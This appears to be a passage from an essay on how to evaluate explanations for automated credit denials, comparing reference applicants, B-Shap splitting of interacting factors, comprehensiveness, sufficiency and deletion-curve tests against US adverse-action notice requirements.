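Shanklin and colleagues work out which faithfulness test would rank notices in the same order as this procedure. The test replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values. With four factors, replacing one particular factor gets twice the weight of replacing one particular pair. For each replacement, the test measures the drop in log-odds and the share of the notice's factors it replaced. The notice's score is the correlation between the two.

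They prove that, for notices of equal length, this test gives the same ranking as the average B-Shap contribution of the named factors. The bank's procedure therefore always scores best on it, as expected from Zhou and Shah's duality of definition and evaluation. That score is not evidence that the procedure is right, but the test does show which choices a lender would have to defend.

### The approved applicant used for comparison

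The choice of reference has the clearest support. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval limit, because the notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. Congress also wanted notices to help people see where they fell short, which a profile just above the limit shows better than an excellent one.

The procedure allows such a reference, but the illustration uses the 75th percentile of each variable, a profile with a default probability of 1.6%. The applicant missed the limit by 0.22 in log-odds, while the explanation divides up the whole difference of 3.24 between the applicant and that profile. Most of that difference is between a barely acceptable applicant and a very good one.

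Shanklin and colleagues find legal support for a reference near the passing score in a method the CFPB accepts, which compares an applicant's factor scores with the averages of people who scored at or slightly above that score. But the CFPB also accepts a comparison with the averages of all applicants, so the law permits a reference near the passing score without requiring one. The purpose of the notice is a stronger argument for using one.

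Even among references near the approval cutoff, the choice of reference can change which factor contributes most to a denial. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a simulated applicant who recently fell seriously behind on payments and uses 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. Late payments contribute most to the difference when the applicant is compared with a broad sample of people who narrowly passed, but revolving credit use contributes most when the comparison is with people who passed despite payment histories more like the applicant's, and who use 27% of their credit on average.

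The applicant and the model are the same in both comparisons, but the main reason for the refusal changes. Each reason is correct for its comparison group, and the regulation does not specify which group to use.

### Dividing a joint effect

The treatment of interactions is harder to justify. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use raise an applicant's log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments and credit inquiries independently add 3 and 2.5. B-Shap splits the joint effect, giving 2 each to short history and high use, so the two reasons listed on a notice would be late payments and inquiries.

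Correcting the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. These notices are also meant to help people find errors, but if the lender's record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

The table compares three possible notices on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The tests replace removed features with their reference values. Scores on both tests are in log-odds, and higher is better.

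| Reasons named | Drop when these are replaced | Log-odds above the reference when only these are kept | Total B-Shap contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Short history, late payments | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Short history, high credit use | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The notice with short history and late payments scores better on comprehensiveness, and the bank's choice scores better on sufficiency. When factors interact only in pairs, the B-Shap total is exactly halfway between the two results. If a notice names only one factor of an interacting pair, replacing that factor removes the whole joint effect, keeping it without its partner preserves none of the effect, and its B-Shap value includes half.

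Adding the two tests' results, as the symmetric relevance gain does for opposite removal orders, would therefore reproduce the bank's ranking of these notices, but it would not show that splitting joint effects equally is the right way to choose principal reasons.

Ranking factors by what changing each one alone would do also doesn't work in every case. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so the method treats both as having no effect. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice is a reason against the bank's ranking in some cases, but that this purpose does not provide a rule to replace it.

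Their test also doesn't settle how many reasons a notice should give, because it compares only notices of the same length. In the bank's example, a second applicant has a predicted default probability of 85.8%. Overdue accounts contribute 4.48 to the difference in log-odds, credit age 1.79, inquiries 0, credit use −0.02 and balances −0.33. A notice with three reasons would have to include inquiries, on which the applicant does not differ from the reference. If the lender ranked by absolute value instead, the third reason would be balances, which made this applicant look less risky.

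### What a deletion curve would test here

A lender could replace an applicant's factors with reference values in the order the explanation ranks them and record how the log-odds fall. This would help catch one kind of false notice. If a lender named a harmless factor that the model hardly uses, replacing it first would barely change the log-odds.

In the example with the joint effect, the bank's order has an AOPC of 5.5 over all four removals, while the best order has 6.0. The best order is short credit history, late payments, inquiries, and then high credit use. The curve would show that the bank's notice is missing something, but the best order puts short credit history first and high credit use last, even though they have identical roles. Naming these two interacting factors first gives an AOPC of only 4.9.

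The replacement values must also describe a possible applicant. Credit use is the balance divided by the limit, so replacing only one of these three numbers creates a record that no one could have. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by replacing all three together, but they do not check whether the new values are plausible given the rest of the record. Nair and colleagues likewise group closely related variables, because a model can be unreliable for combinations absent from its data.

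AOPC would leave out several things that matter for a notice:

- **The approval limit.** If the applicant in the example is 3.5 above the limit, correcting the credit history alone would lead to approval, while correcting the late payments alone would not. AOPC averages the drops without using the limit.
- **The length of the notice.** A complete curve also grades the order of factors that the notice would never mention. Comprehensiveness for just the named factors is closer to what the applicant receives.
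- **Decisions made outside the model.** If an applicant passes the scoring model and an employee then refuses the loan, CFPB requires reasons from the employee's review. If a bankruptcy leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name the bankruptcy. A curve computed on the scoring model could look excellent in both cases while the notice gave the wrong reason.

### Two meanings of "objective"

A deletion test of credit explanations would be objective in the sense that Samek and colleagues and Petsiuk and colleagues meant, because nobody would have to judge which factors ought to matter. People also call a result objective if every reasonable test would agree on it. The test results for the three notices are not objective in this second sense, although anyone could repeat each calculation and get the same numbers.

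In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using human judgement to evaluate whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. But they find that researchers have no consistent formal definition of faithfulness and use tests that depend on unstated assumptions. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete".

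Removal tests rely on the assumption that parts of an input contribute independently of each other. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency give conflicting results for the three notices only because credit history and credit use interact.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail somewhere, and they propose measuring whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input. A lender would then need evidence that the method is faithful enough for refused applicants, not just a good average over all applicants.

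The opposing view is that different tests imperfectly measure the same quantity, so better procedures should make their results agree. Some evidence fits this view. On CIFAR-10, filling in removed pixels less conspicuously made the two removal orders agree much more, and the symmetric relevance gain reduced the number of different method rankings across 40 set-ups.

Shanklin and colleagues reply that their scheme reproduces each test exactly, so the tests must differ in what they measure and not just in how well they measure it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because two tests can have different formulas and still measure the same quantity. For example, a mercury thermometer measures the length of a column and an electrical one measures resistance, but both are imperfect measures of temperature.

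Shanklin and colleagues' four-feature model is better evidence because every score is known exactly, so measurement error cannot explain why the tests disagree. Someone who thinks only one of the tests measures faithfulness would have to explain why, for example, keeping the marked features matters more than removing them. They argue that the right test depends on what people take the explanation to claim, which a list of features does not settle.

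Explanations for a credit denial can disagree because of measurement error or because they compare the applicant with different reference groups. Suppose a lender compares each refused applicant with the average of a random sample of 50 people who narrowly passed. If another sample of 50 produces a different main reason, the disagreement is measurement error, and a larger sample will reduce it. A larger sample will not settle whether the lender should compare the applicant with everyone who narrowly passed or only with those who have a similar payment history.
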